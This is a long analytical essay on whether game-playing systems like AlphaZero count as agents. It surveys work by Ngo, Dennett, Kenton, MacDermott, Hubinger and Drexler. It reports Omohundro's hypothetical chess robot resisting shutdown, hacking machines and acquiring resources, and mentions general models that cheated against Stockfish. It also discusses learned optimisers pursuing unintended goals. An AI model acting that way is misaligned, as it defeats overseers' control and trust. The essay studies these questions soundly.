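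Jebari and Lundborg credit Linda Linsefors with the objection that machines acting in the real world might be different. For example, an automated lawnmower might learn that sticks get in its way and come to want to remove the tree that drops them. Jebari and Lundborg reply that people read too much into such machines. A Roomba vacuum cleaner seems to want a clean room, but its instructions are more like "change direction after hitting something", so learning about trees or dirt would not give it any more to do.

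This argument works for the Roomba because it doesn't choose actions by their predicted effect on the room. Linsefors's objection would apply to a mower that compared plans by how much grass each would cut. Jebari and Lundborg are right that being in the real world makes no fundamental difference, but that also means the Roomba example is less reassuring about a planner inside a game than they suggest.

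### Ngo's reply

In *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, disputes both their terminology and their account of new desires. He first points out that the published article misquotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence. They define it by how well an agent can achieve goals across many environments, but the article adds "its" before "goals".

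Legg and Hutter's measure covers all computable environments, each with its own reward, so a highly intelligent agent has to be able to achieve many different goals, which AlphaZero cannot do. If intelligence were instead the ability to achieve one's own goals, an agent could be superintelligent by having one easy goal. Ngo objects that even a rock would then qualify if it had the goal of behaving like a rock, since it would do this better than people, who eventually have to eat and sleep.

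The preprint defines intelligence as the ability to change the world in accordance with one's desires, rather than using Legg and Hutter's definition. This excludes the rock, but a good thermostat would still count as superintelligent. Ngo's criticism is fair, but none of the argument's five steps mentions intelligence. Jebari and Lundborg could call AlphaZero "very good at chess" instead without weakening the argument.

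He also thinks it is misleading to say that thermostats and vacuum cleaners have desires, since we can explain what they do by what people designed them for. He regards this as mostly a dispute about words.

His more serious objection is to the published article's claim that "desires can only be reinforced from within". If every desire came from an earlier one, an agent could never have a first desire. The objection refutes the sentence he quotes, but not the third premise as stated in the abstracts of both versions. The abstracts allow for an outside influence, so a programmer can supply the first desire.

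Ngo then distinguishes two ways in which desires arise. An agent may adopt a new desire as a means of satisfying an old one, as the rabbit does with the salad, or something may modify the system itself. In his example of the second, an AI trained to play the video game StarCraft begins with no desires and ends up wanting to win because an optimiser has adjusted its parameters.

### Is training part of the agent?

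This view depends on whether the optimiser counts as an outside influence. Ngo notes that some writers treat the player and the optimiser as separate, and others treat them as two modules of a single agent. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes such a system as an agent with desires plus a "little demon" that manipulates those desires, so the demon is part of the system but outside the agent.

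If "the agent" means the system that plays the game, the third premise holds. AlphaZero's search can adopt pushing a pawn as a subgoal, but it cannot change what counts as a win. Under this definition, training counts as an outside influence, as a programmer would. The argument therefore works, but it shows only that a fully trained system will not acquire new goals by playing.

The premise fails if the agent includes the training process, because changes to the weights then happen inside the agent and can give the player a new aim that isn't derived from an old one. Ngo argues that such an agent could start without general agency and develop it if its training environment were complex enough. Whether general agency emerged spontaneously or accidentally would then depend only on where someone drew the boundary of the agent.

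Jebari and Lundborg might answer that a player combined with an optimiser is already general, because the optimiser can improve players for many different tasks. Ngo anticipates this answer and points out that Bostrom's own example of a powerful search process, evolutionary search, is also a kind of optimiser. If optimisers make a system general, Bostrom was never describing a specialised agent that becomes general, and Jebari and Lundborg are criticising a position he did not hold. Ngo thinks it is a stretch to call either system a general agent, since blind optimisation can produce general agents without being one.

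AlphaZero would not become general on either reading. After another thousand hours of self-play, it would still take in chess positions and output chess moves. But if training is part of the agent, AlphaZero stays specialised because its training contains only chess, and the premises don't include that fact. Much the same procedure in a richer environment might produce something far more general, and the argument gives no reason to think otherwise.

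So the fourth premise holds, mostly because it is such a modest claim, and the third holds only for systems that nobody is training. This restriction on the third premise weakens the practical conclusion. Jebari and Lundborg call their result good news because it suggests that monitoring and guiding AI development could realistically limit the creation of general agents. But if ordinary training counts as an outside influence, monitors have to check every large training run for desires that nobody intended.

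### Agency that training produces

A comment under Ngo's reply makes a similar complaint more bluntly. The commenter says that the article leaves out anything resembling mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the one its designers trained it on. The commenter says it also leaves out imitation. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned to predict text, much of it written by people pursuing goals. The commenter suggests that a model might learn agency because agency helps it predict what agents write.

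Jebari and Lundborg can classify any such system as another Iron Ore AI that was general all along. The commenter calls this circular, because an iron ore agent is one with dangerous hidden agency, and the only way to find out whether AlphaZero or GPT-3 is one would be to run it.

The complaint is largely fair. The general models that cheated against Stockfish began with training to predict the next word, an instruction that sounds about as unproductive as a thermostat's. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that companies had set out to build general systems, so nothing emerged spontaneously. But they would still need a way to recognise a productive desire before it led to anything surprising, and their definition does not provide one.

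Participants in *Superintelligence 16*, an online discussion of the part of Bostrom's book on search processes, disagreed about where such agents could arise. One argued that a search can find an agent whose goals may differ from those of the search. Another trusted ordinary constraint solvers, programs that look for a solution satisfying a list of conditions, because he could pause one and predict its next steps. He thought only opaque processes, such as those using neural networks, could generate an agent internally. By his reasoning, any agent inside AlphaZero would arise in its neural network, which people can't easily read, rather than in its search tree, which they can inspect.

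### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had used chess to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claims that unless its makers design it very carefully, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would even resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. (Formal work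 on agents that can change their goals examines this last claim in detail.)

Actual chess programs do none of this. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers define, and that more computing power would not take the program outside that space. It argues that widening the space to include actions beyond chess assumes what Omohundro set out to prove. The post adds that someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

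In a 2008 talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes "actions in the world" to accomplish its goal, and he assumes it can model the future effects of those actions. His robot is an example of what can follow from these assumptions, so it isn't evidence about a program that doesn't meet them.

"Narrow" can describe a system's goal, its model or its available actions, and the robot is narrow only in the first respect.

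| System | Goal | Model | Available actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Win the current game | Chess positions | Legal moves |
| Omohundro's robot | Win as many games as possible | People, computers and itself, as well as chess | Anything it can do in the world |
| Iron Ore AI, at first | Produce pig iron | Very little | Enough to learn and improve itself |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a chess AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but treats goal-directedness as only one of three properties an AI needs to pose the dangers the paper describes.

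Making a goal narrower need not make a system safer. Omohundro's talk describes a robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it doesn't need to play chess and can increase the number directly. A commenter under Ngo's reply similarly contrasts a robot whose code makes it twitch with one that tries to twitch as many times as possible before something destroys it. The second robot's aim is very narrow, but it has a reason to protect itself that the first robot lacks.

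If AlphaZero's designers changed its goal to winning as many games as possible over its lifetime, it would still have no way to predict or arrange the next game. If they connected it to the internet without changing its model, it could not predict what any message would do. If they gave it a model of people but still limited it to legal moves, it could set traps for its particular human opponent. With both the model of people and the internet connection, it could try bribery even with its original goal.

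## The view that agency is settled by tests of behaviour and adaptation

Jebari and Lundborg start with a system's desires and leave open how to detect them. Other writers start with a test, counting a system as an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well, or if changing the effects of its actions would change how it acts. Both tests draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who introduced his idea using the example of a chess computer.

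### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three stances a player can take to predict a computer opponent's next move.

From the physical stance, the computer's opponent predicts its move by tracing the electricity through the machine. This would succeed in principle but take a hopeless amount of work, and no other stance can predict a breakdown. From the design stance, the opponent assumes that every part works and predicts the move by following the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, the opponent works out which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to play it.

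That information may include facts about the opponent. Dennett says his forecast could depend on whether he thinks the computer knows that he can't see four moves ahead. AlphaZero's information would be much more limited, since it has only the position and the rules.

Dennett thought the best game-playing programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human opponent. Dennett was willing to call its information beliefs and its goals desires, and he thought it was a mistake to worry about whether it really had either, because the labels don't change the predictions. The choice of stance is practical, so a repairman can take the physical stance towards the same computer without contradicting a player who treats it as an opponent.

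The intentional stance is only worth adopting if it predicts better than the alternatives. This is a reply to the objection that the view seems to count too many things as agents, since we could say that a stone falls because it wants to reach the ground. The stance doesn't predict a stone's behaviour better than physics does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that wanting to reach the ground would not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

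Superhuman programs raise a different problem. Dennett admits that his forecasts may fail if he is worse than the computer at finding the best move. Everyone is worse than Stockfish, so the intentional stance predicts the result but not the moves, as with Deep Blue. But anyone can download Stockfish, run a second copy on the same settings, and predict most of its moves from the design stance. Dennett could accept this, because he defines an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. Stockfish's status would then depend partly on the observer's equipment, which is not what most people want to know about when they ask whether it is an agent.

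### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" follows a rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. An "agent" chooses actions that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

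P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent explanations, averaged over all the goals considered, and M_d is the corresponding probability under the device explanations. If M_g were 0.1 and M_d were 0.001, the probability that the system is an agent would be 0.1 / 0.101, or about 99%.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the square in front of it. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent, with odds of nearly 100,000 to one, because simple reflexes would have been very unlikely to get it there at all.

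The verdict can also depend on which explanations the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards another. The device explanations fitted this path better if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanations fitted far better if it could change its goal.

Orseau and colleagues did not run the calculation on a game-playing program, but they discuss AlphaGo's policy network playing without any tree search. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. They conclude that even a purely reactive system can strongly invite the intentional stance. Yudkowsky would disagree about this network, because he calls AlphaGo consequentialist on the grounds that it searches. Without the search, the network is closer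 to his Pong player, which repeats moves that used to win.

The argument from short descriptions is less secure than it looks, because "search every line to the end and play a move that wins" is also an input-output rule that a short program could carry out. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge more generally that if only program length counts, any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a limited amount of length, roughly that of a program that does the planning. They suggest also penalising computing time, which would rule out searching chess to the end. But agent explanations are not penalised for the time their planning takes, so almost everything may then look like an agent. The paper therefore suggests a handicap for agent explanations, such as doubling the penalty for a complicated goal. The size of this handicap could well decide whether a chess engine counts as an agent.

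### Acting differently when the world is different

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue against Orseau and colleagues using the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Nothing could stop the water better, so a test based only on what the rock does may wrongly count it as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues instead call something an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe stays the same size if someone widens the pipe, but a firm will change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price.

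Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it 30% of the time. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to find out, since even a perfect agent cannot respond to a change it cannot detect. If the mouse switches to going left, it has adapted.

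Further experiments can show what the mouse's goal is. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that every agent always chooses optimally.

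Kenton and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that, under their definition, a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, but the training process is. Most systems trained this way end up with a fixed policy, and would behave differently in a changed environment only if someone retrained them. Ngo's dispute with Jebari and Lundborg also depended on whether to include the training. Kenton and colleagues think it should often be included when the purpose is to detect goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

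### A score instead of a verdict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given goal, it is

MEG = max_q E[Σ (log q(d) − log (1/k))]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the option the system takes and k is the number of options it had. E is the average over the situations the system meets and what it does in them. Each q is a prediction of the system's behaviour that assumes a certain level of success at the goal and is otherwise as random as possible. The score measures how much better predictions based on the goal match the system's choices than random guessing does.

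Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing between the two sides gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well.)

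In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a windy grid where a character has to reach a goal without going over a cliff. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square long, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when it was two, three and four squares long. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

They also used an algorithm to find the goal that best predicted the behaviour. The score for this goal stayed between 32 and 36 at every goal length, because the optimal policies always headed for the nearest goal squares. So when the true goal was longer, a narrower goal explained the behaviour better than the true one did.

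This supports an objection from Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that any system that isn't random would be perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so they recommend defining goals over outcomes instead. They treat the score as evidence from a chosen set of variables, and say that a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

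One of their theorems bears on whether AlphaZero's goal is to reach a winning position or to win the match. If its moves affect the match only through the final position, its score for the position must be at least as high as its score for the match. A system whose goal was to win the match would therefore also have a high score for the position.

Nobody could measure AlphaZero's score exactly anyway, because the predictions depend on how good each move is, which is unknown for most chess positions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in large settings. Rajcic and Søgaard add that it becomes harder still when two agents respond to each other, as chess players do. An experimenter could avoid this added difficulty by using a fixed program as the opponent, but the score would then apply only to games against that program.

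### Changing a rule of chess

The tests give different verdicts on the earlier example in which stalemate becomes a win. Someone updates the simulator but does not retrain the network, so the network still undervalues distant stalemates. None of the three papers considers this case, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions.

Suppose White has only two legal moves. One stalemates Black, and the other keeps a small advantage that the search values at 0.3. Under the old rules, the stalemate gave up this advantage, so the policy output gives it a probability of 0.01. With the simplified selection rule and c = 1.5, the search runs about 580 simulations on the other move before it first tries the stalemate. The simulator then returns a finished game worth +1, and all later simulations go to the stalemate.

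AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so it needs about 1,160 simulations to choose the stalemate. At its match speed, this takes about a fiftieth of a second. With 800 simulations, the number it used for each move in training, it would still play the old move, even though it had already found the win. The network slows the search's adaptation to the new rule.

We can compare AlphaZero with an imaginary table that lists the move it would have played in every position under the old rules, and with the policy network playing without search. Suppose we test all three and a retrained AlphaZero on 100 positions with two legal moves each, only one of which is right. The new rule changes the right move in five positions, and AlphaZero's search finds the new right move in four of them. We can treat each position as a separate decision, like the mouse's, and add up the scores.

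| System | Adapts to the new rule? | Right moves | MEG for winning under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed table of moves | No | 95 | 49.5 |
| Policy network alone | No | 95 | 49.5 |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes, where the search reaches | 99 | 63.7 |
| Retrained AlphaZero | Yes, through training as well as search | 100 | 69.3 |

Before the rule changed, the table and AlphaZero made the same moves, so a test based only on those moves could not tell them apart. Changing the rule reveals a difference between them. The table still scores as quite goal-directed because most of its old moves remain good, but the test of adaptation does not count them.

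The claim that a trained policy is not an agent fits AlphaZero's policy network but not the system as a whole. AlphaZero's weights are fixed, but its search computes each move afresh using the simulator. The playing system therefore has some claim to be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, even when considered apart from its training process.

### Ignorance or a different goal

The table's moves still perfectly fit the goal of winning under the old rules. If Orseau and colleagues' calculation included that goal, it could count the table as an agent playing the old game. But the table would make the same moves if it were an agent that wanted to win the new game and wrongly believed that stalemate is a draw.

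The same difficulty affects any imperfect reasoner, since a bad player who wants to win and a good player who wants to lose may both give away a queen. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes earlier results on when observers can overcome it. An observer who sees everything and can design new environments can in principle identify a system's goal by experiment, provided the system maximises its utility perfectly in all of them. But there are strict limits on what an observer can infer when the system's internal model doesn't match its environment, as happens with AlphaZero after the rule change because its network is out of date.

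MacDermott and colleagues partly allow for imperfect reasoners, since their predictions cover every level of success. But these predictions assume that mistakes become rarer the more they worsen the outcome. AlphaZero's mistakes after the rule change would not fit this pattern, because it would repeatedly miss distant stalemates, even when they decided the game, yet find much less important moves elsewhere.

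A more promising reply is to measure ability separately. Tom Everitt, who worked on both *Discovering Agents* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a method for this with colleagues, which Rajcic and Søgaard describe. It estimates what a system can do in controlled tasks, then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. An experimenter could give AlphaZero more thinking time, though extra time would not change the table's move. If AlphaZero then chose the stalemate, its earlier choice was probably due to too little search rather than a different goal.

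MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that looking inside a system could reveal its goals more reliably than observing its behaviour, though in 2024 they considered this less practical for neural networks. Looking inside is easier for the part of AlphaZero that isn't a neural network, because anyone with the code could read how the program scores a stalemate.

### Where the system ends

Kenton and colleagues' test requires the system to find out about the change, as a person can from a single sentence. But the simulator is part of AlphaZero's playing system, so we could say that whoever edited it altered the program, as one might alter an entry in the table, and that AlphaZero did not adapt to anything.

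This objection has some force, but one change to the simulator gives AlphaZero better moves in a vast number of positions that the editor never considered, whereas the table needs a new entry for each. It therefore seems fair to treat the edit as information that AlphaZero uses, even though the system can't receive it any other way.

If tournament officials changed the stalemate rule and nobody edited the simulator, AlphaZero would keep avoiding stalemate indefinitely. Further self-play wouldn't help, because it would also use the old rules. A human player would learn of the change from the announcement, or at least from the results.

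Kenton and colleagues give another example of how the boundary matters, using a common design in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward for each. When they model the parts separately, their procedure finds two agents, an actor that aims to follow the critic's advice and a critic that aims to make accurate predictions. When they group the parts together, it finds one agent. They regard both descriptions as accurate and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

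MacDermott and colleagues think this dependence goes too far. A diagram of the same mouse can include or omit separate variables for how its surroundings and its own policy might change. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the diagram that includes them, although both diagrams describe essentially the same situation. MEG gives both the same score, but it also depends on which outcomes the observer measures.

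*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that anyone judging whether a system is an agent must first decide where the system ends and what counts as the source of its actions, and that there is often more than one plausible choice. That does not make every answer arbitrary. People who disagree about whether to call AlphaZero's playing system an agent can still agree that it adapts when its simulator is edited and does not adapt to a rule change that nobody enters into the simulator.

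## The view that agency is several separable properties

Disputes over whether AlphaZero is an agent may persist because "agent" refers to several properties that usually occur together in people and animals but can occur separately in machines. If so, AlphaZero may have some of them to a very high degree and lack others entirely, which a yes-or-no answer would not show.

### Ngo's six properties

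Richard Ngo, who disputed Jebari and Lundborg's account of desires, lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed. Each is a matter of degree, and he doesn't claim the list is complete. He prefers to look at how a system thinks because he finds purely behavioural definitions too weak. Dennett's intentional stance, for example, works only if the observer already has some idea of the system's likely goals, which are hard to know for a new kind of neural network.

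According to Ngo, a calculator probably has none of the six properties, while artificial general intelligence (AGI), as people traditionally imagine it, has all six. He considers a GPS navigator consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers around congestion. He does not rate AlphaZero, so the ratings and reasons in the table are inferred from his descriptions of the properties, which the table paraphrases.

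| Property | Ngo's description | AlphaZero (inferred) | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | None | Its search represents positions and moves, but no program or computer that makes them |
| Planning | It considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | High, in chess only | It compares thousands of continuations, but every step in them is a legal move |
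| Consequentialism | It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | High | It favours moves that lead to good results, though the policy output influences which moves it examines |
| Scale | Its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods | Very low | Nothing beyond the board or after the game can change a move's score |
| Coherence | It is unified in carrying out the one plan it judges best | High | It keeps one scoring rule all game, and the whole search feeds into one choice |
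| Flexibility | It adapts its plans as circumstances change | High on the board, none off it | It searches again after every reply, but cannot respond to an announcement that the rules have changed |

The rating for coherence is the easiest to dispute. Ngo's example of incoherence is a person whose quick intuitions and slower reasoning have different goals. After the stalemate rule changes, AlphaZero's policy output and search conflict in a similar way, but an outdated estimate of how to win isn't a second goal.

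Ngo told a reader that a system should count as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of the six properties. AlphaZero scores highly on four, at least on the board, so it probably qualifies by this rule. The two it lacks, self-awareness and scale, matter more than the count. A system that doesn't represent itself cannot plan to protect itself, and gathering money or preventing a shutdown helps a system only if its goal is large enough in scale for money or a shutdown to affect it. Ngo singles out scale as crucial for AIs that act in the real world.

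Ngo's account of scale also helps with the question of whether AlphaZero wants to win by any means or only by playing good moves. He asks the same question about an AI that is rewarded for solving maths problems and never has a chance to acquire more computers during training. It may have learned the goal of solving the problems by any means possible, or only by thinking about them. Ngo compares the second kind of goal to his own goal of putting a cup on a table. If he somehow had to bring about world peace first, he would give up, even though he has nothing against world peace, because his goal only applied in ordinary circumstances. Another reader thought that the goal was the same in both cases and that the difference was in how much agency the system has. Either description fits AlphaZero equally well, because it considers only moves.

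### Optimisers that search inside

A narrower definition covers only one of these abilities. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

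Stockfish and AlphaZero both qualify as optimisers, and Hubinger and colleagues describe the best programs for Go, chess and shogi as hand-built optimisers.

The definition does not require the options or the objective to be broad. A program that tries every seating plan for a dinner and picks the one that separates the most guests who dislike each other is also an optimiser. Searching deeper would make a chess engine better at optimising chess moves, but it would remain just as narrow. AlphaZero's training process is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible network weights for ones with low prediction error.

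Ngo thinks the definition should separate this kind of step-by-step adjustment from planning towards a goal. He also finds "explicitly represents" hard to apply to a human brain. The phrase is easy to apply to a chess engine's rule that a win is worth +1, but harder to apply to whatever AlphaZero's network has learned about good positions. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

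They also explain why board games reward search. Training can prepare good responses in advance, or it can produce a system that works out its own responses when it needs them. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the number of policies still in the running. Producing a system that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x), and training divides the remainder among the N situations. Each situation then gets a total of

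(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this total largest. Let P be 1,000, and suppose 20 bits of search cost 200. With five situations, preparation alone supplies 200 bits for each, and adding search lowers the total to 160 + 20 = 180. With a hundred situations, preparation alone supplies only 10 bits for each, and adding search raises the total to 8 + 20 = 28.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it fits chess well, because most games soon reach a position that never came up in training. Chess therefore has an enormous N even though nothing in it lies outside the board. The variety that makes search worthwhile is different from the breadth that makes an agent general. AlphaZero's success also doesn't show that training would discover search without help, since its designers wrote the search themselves. (Studies of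 planning inside networks address that question directly.)

### Planning in one context and imitating in another

An unfinished online dialogue between Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott divides agency more finely. MacDermott, who also worked on MEG, argues that there need not be "a single dial of consequentialism", because one system can be consequentialist about some of its choices and not others. It might choose chess moves by explicit look-ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect on anyone.

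They have in mind an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning research project, which would require it to plan, test its ideas and revise them. MacDermott thinks it could do all this without ever considering breaking into a server to get more processors, even if it knew how. He separates the range of things a system knows about from the range of things it plans over. He imagines an AI that has learned, largely from human examples, to combine certain habits of work that don't include hacking, not a ruthless planner with a list of forbidden actions.

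Gillen accepts the separation for less capable systems but expects it to weaken as they become more general. Researchers constantly notice that they lack some piece of knowledge, find it, and plan with it. An AI that makes new discoveries must have learned to do this across thousands of varied problems. It would be strange if it could run an experiment to fill a gap in its knowledge but couldn't use what it already knew about computers. Gillen adds that looking for processors is closer to the AI's ordinary work than the most original parts of the project are, so an AI that can handle those parts should be able to look for processors too.

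MacDermott says he cannot refute this last point, but he doubts that a system can reach all its knowledge equally well from every context. A language model may name Tom Cruise's mother correctly but fail to name her son when given her name. Gillen replies that the habit of looking for useful knowledge would operate everywhere, even if it sometimes found nothing. He also expects this habit to weaken many of the others. For example, a research AI that training had pushed towards one style would eventually notice which kinds of ideas it never had and try to correct for this.

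MacDermott and Gillen also disagree about a chess example. MacDermott compares two programs that use the same tree search, one with excellent learned evaluations and the other with a few crude rules. The first behaves much more as if it were consistently pursuing wins, but he thinks it does no more consequentialist reasoning than the second. Gillen thinks MacDermott is confusing coherence with skill. AlphaZero's training partly supports MacDermott. Its play went from hopeless to superhuman while its search procedure stayed the same and only the network improved, so greater ability does not always require a larger share of planning.

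AlphaZero is much less useful for judging Gillen's main claim. It plans only within the game, but it has no knowledge of anything outside the game to use in its planning. The general AI models that cheated against Stockfish are a closer test because they had knowledge of far more than chess and used some of it to win, as Gillen would expect. This is some evidence against a neat separation in systems of this kind, but it does not come close to showing that research ability requires planning throughout.

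### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone needs to combine all these properties in one system. He proposes that AI could instead provide services that each deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. His main example is a superhuman translator, which might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but would use it only to translate. The full collection, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, would include the service of developing new services, so it could grow to cover any task people wanted done.

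AlphaZero fits this description well. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a wiki entry on the proposal, counts reinforcement-learning agents that work in separate episodes as services, and a game of chess is such an episode. Drexler also stresses that AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, as DeepMind did when it kept AlphaZero's weights fixed during play. The same training procedure produced players for three games, so it was a modest service for developing services.

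Drexler argues that strong optimisation for a bounded task tends to keep a system narrow. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its builders leave out anything that would slow it down. Similarly, if developers penalise wasted computation, training should remove abilities that the task doesn't need. AlphaZero illustrates this argument but doesn't test it, because its designers limited it to chess positions and moves before training.

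Drexler uses human organisations as an example of how specialists can do broader work together. A company with a chemical plant employs chemists, engineers and accountants, and the people who coordinate them need only a little of what each specialist knows. Scott Alexander applied the idea to games in *Book Review* (2019). He observed that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs and that there was no reason to write one that did both jobs.

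This example is out of date, since companies now sell single models that can translate, write software and play chess, though not as well as Stockfish. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, says that Drexler neglected foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The post describes an earlier impression, formed from the report, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each job. Drexler's own update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, covers large language models and still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Foundation models don't refute him, since one model can supply many services. But they make Gillen's worry more pressing, because knowledge that Drexler could once have expected to be in separate systems is now in the same network.

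The main objection to Drexler is that agents would outcompete bounded services. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more intelligent and more economically competitive because they can choose what data to acquire, which computations to run and when to use outside software. Ngo similarly expects that the broader a task is, the more valuable it is for an AI to find methods it wasn't trained to use. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that splitting work into restricted services might reduce the chance of training a system that searches. But under their model, training would again favour search if a service mostly faced new situations.

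The pressure would probably be greatest on whatever coordinates the other services. To build a factory, for example, one service could design the building, another could estimate costs and a third could schedule deliveries. The coordinator would still have to predict that a cheaper site will delay the permits, and that the delay will cost more than the site saves. Yudkowsky considers this kind of cross-domain reasoning critical to human intelligence.

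Drexler would keep the coordinator within a fixed budget and deadline and leave strategic decisions to people. He sees little incentive to hand those decisions over, because speed matters less in strategy and people can evaluate the advice they get. This forecast of how organisations will behave could turn out wrong under competition. Drexler himself expects someone to build a general agent unless others prevent it.

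Game-playing systems support Drexler's claim that a bounded service can plan far better than any person. They are poor evidence that a large project can do without a planner that works across domains. A chess move has the same effect on the board whatever happens elsewhere, so planning more widely would have helped AlphaZero very little. Game-playing systems are also weak evidence for Drexler's critics. AlphaZero's results show that search helps in unfamiliar positions, but they don't compare one planner that has a broad domain with a team of narrow ones.

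## How much of the play comes from weighing consequences

Yudkowsky calls AlphaGo consequentialist because it searches. But the search depends on trained neural networks, and if most of AlphaGo's strength comes from their pattern recognition, calling it a consequentialist explains less about why it wins. Strong human players also often see a good move at a glance, and in a one-minute game they have little time for anything else.

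In 2023, a reader of DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper asked on an online forum why a program that can forecast the results of its moves would need to know what people usually do. AlphaGo's value network and search seem to be all a consequentialist needs, but the program also has a policy network that was trained only to predict human experts' moves. AlphaGo was much weaker without the policy network.

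### AlphaGo with parts switched off

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts switched off. Each version had five seconds per move on the same machine. The full program scored each leaf of its search tree by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, which finished the game from that position with fast, crude moves for both sides. On the paper's rating scale, a lead of 230 points means winning 79% of games.

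| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | 2,890 |
| On | Off | On | 2,416 |
| On | On | Off | 2,177 |
| Off | On | On | 2,077 |
| Off | On | Off | 1,655 |
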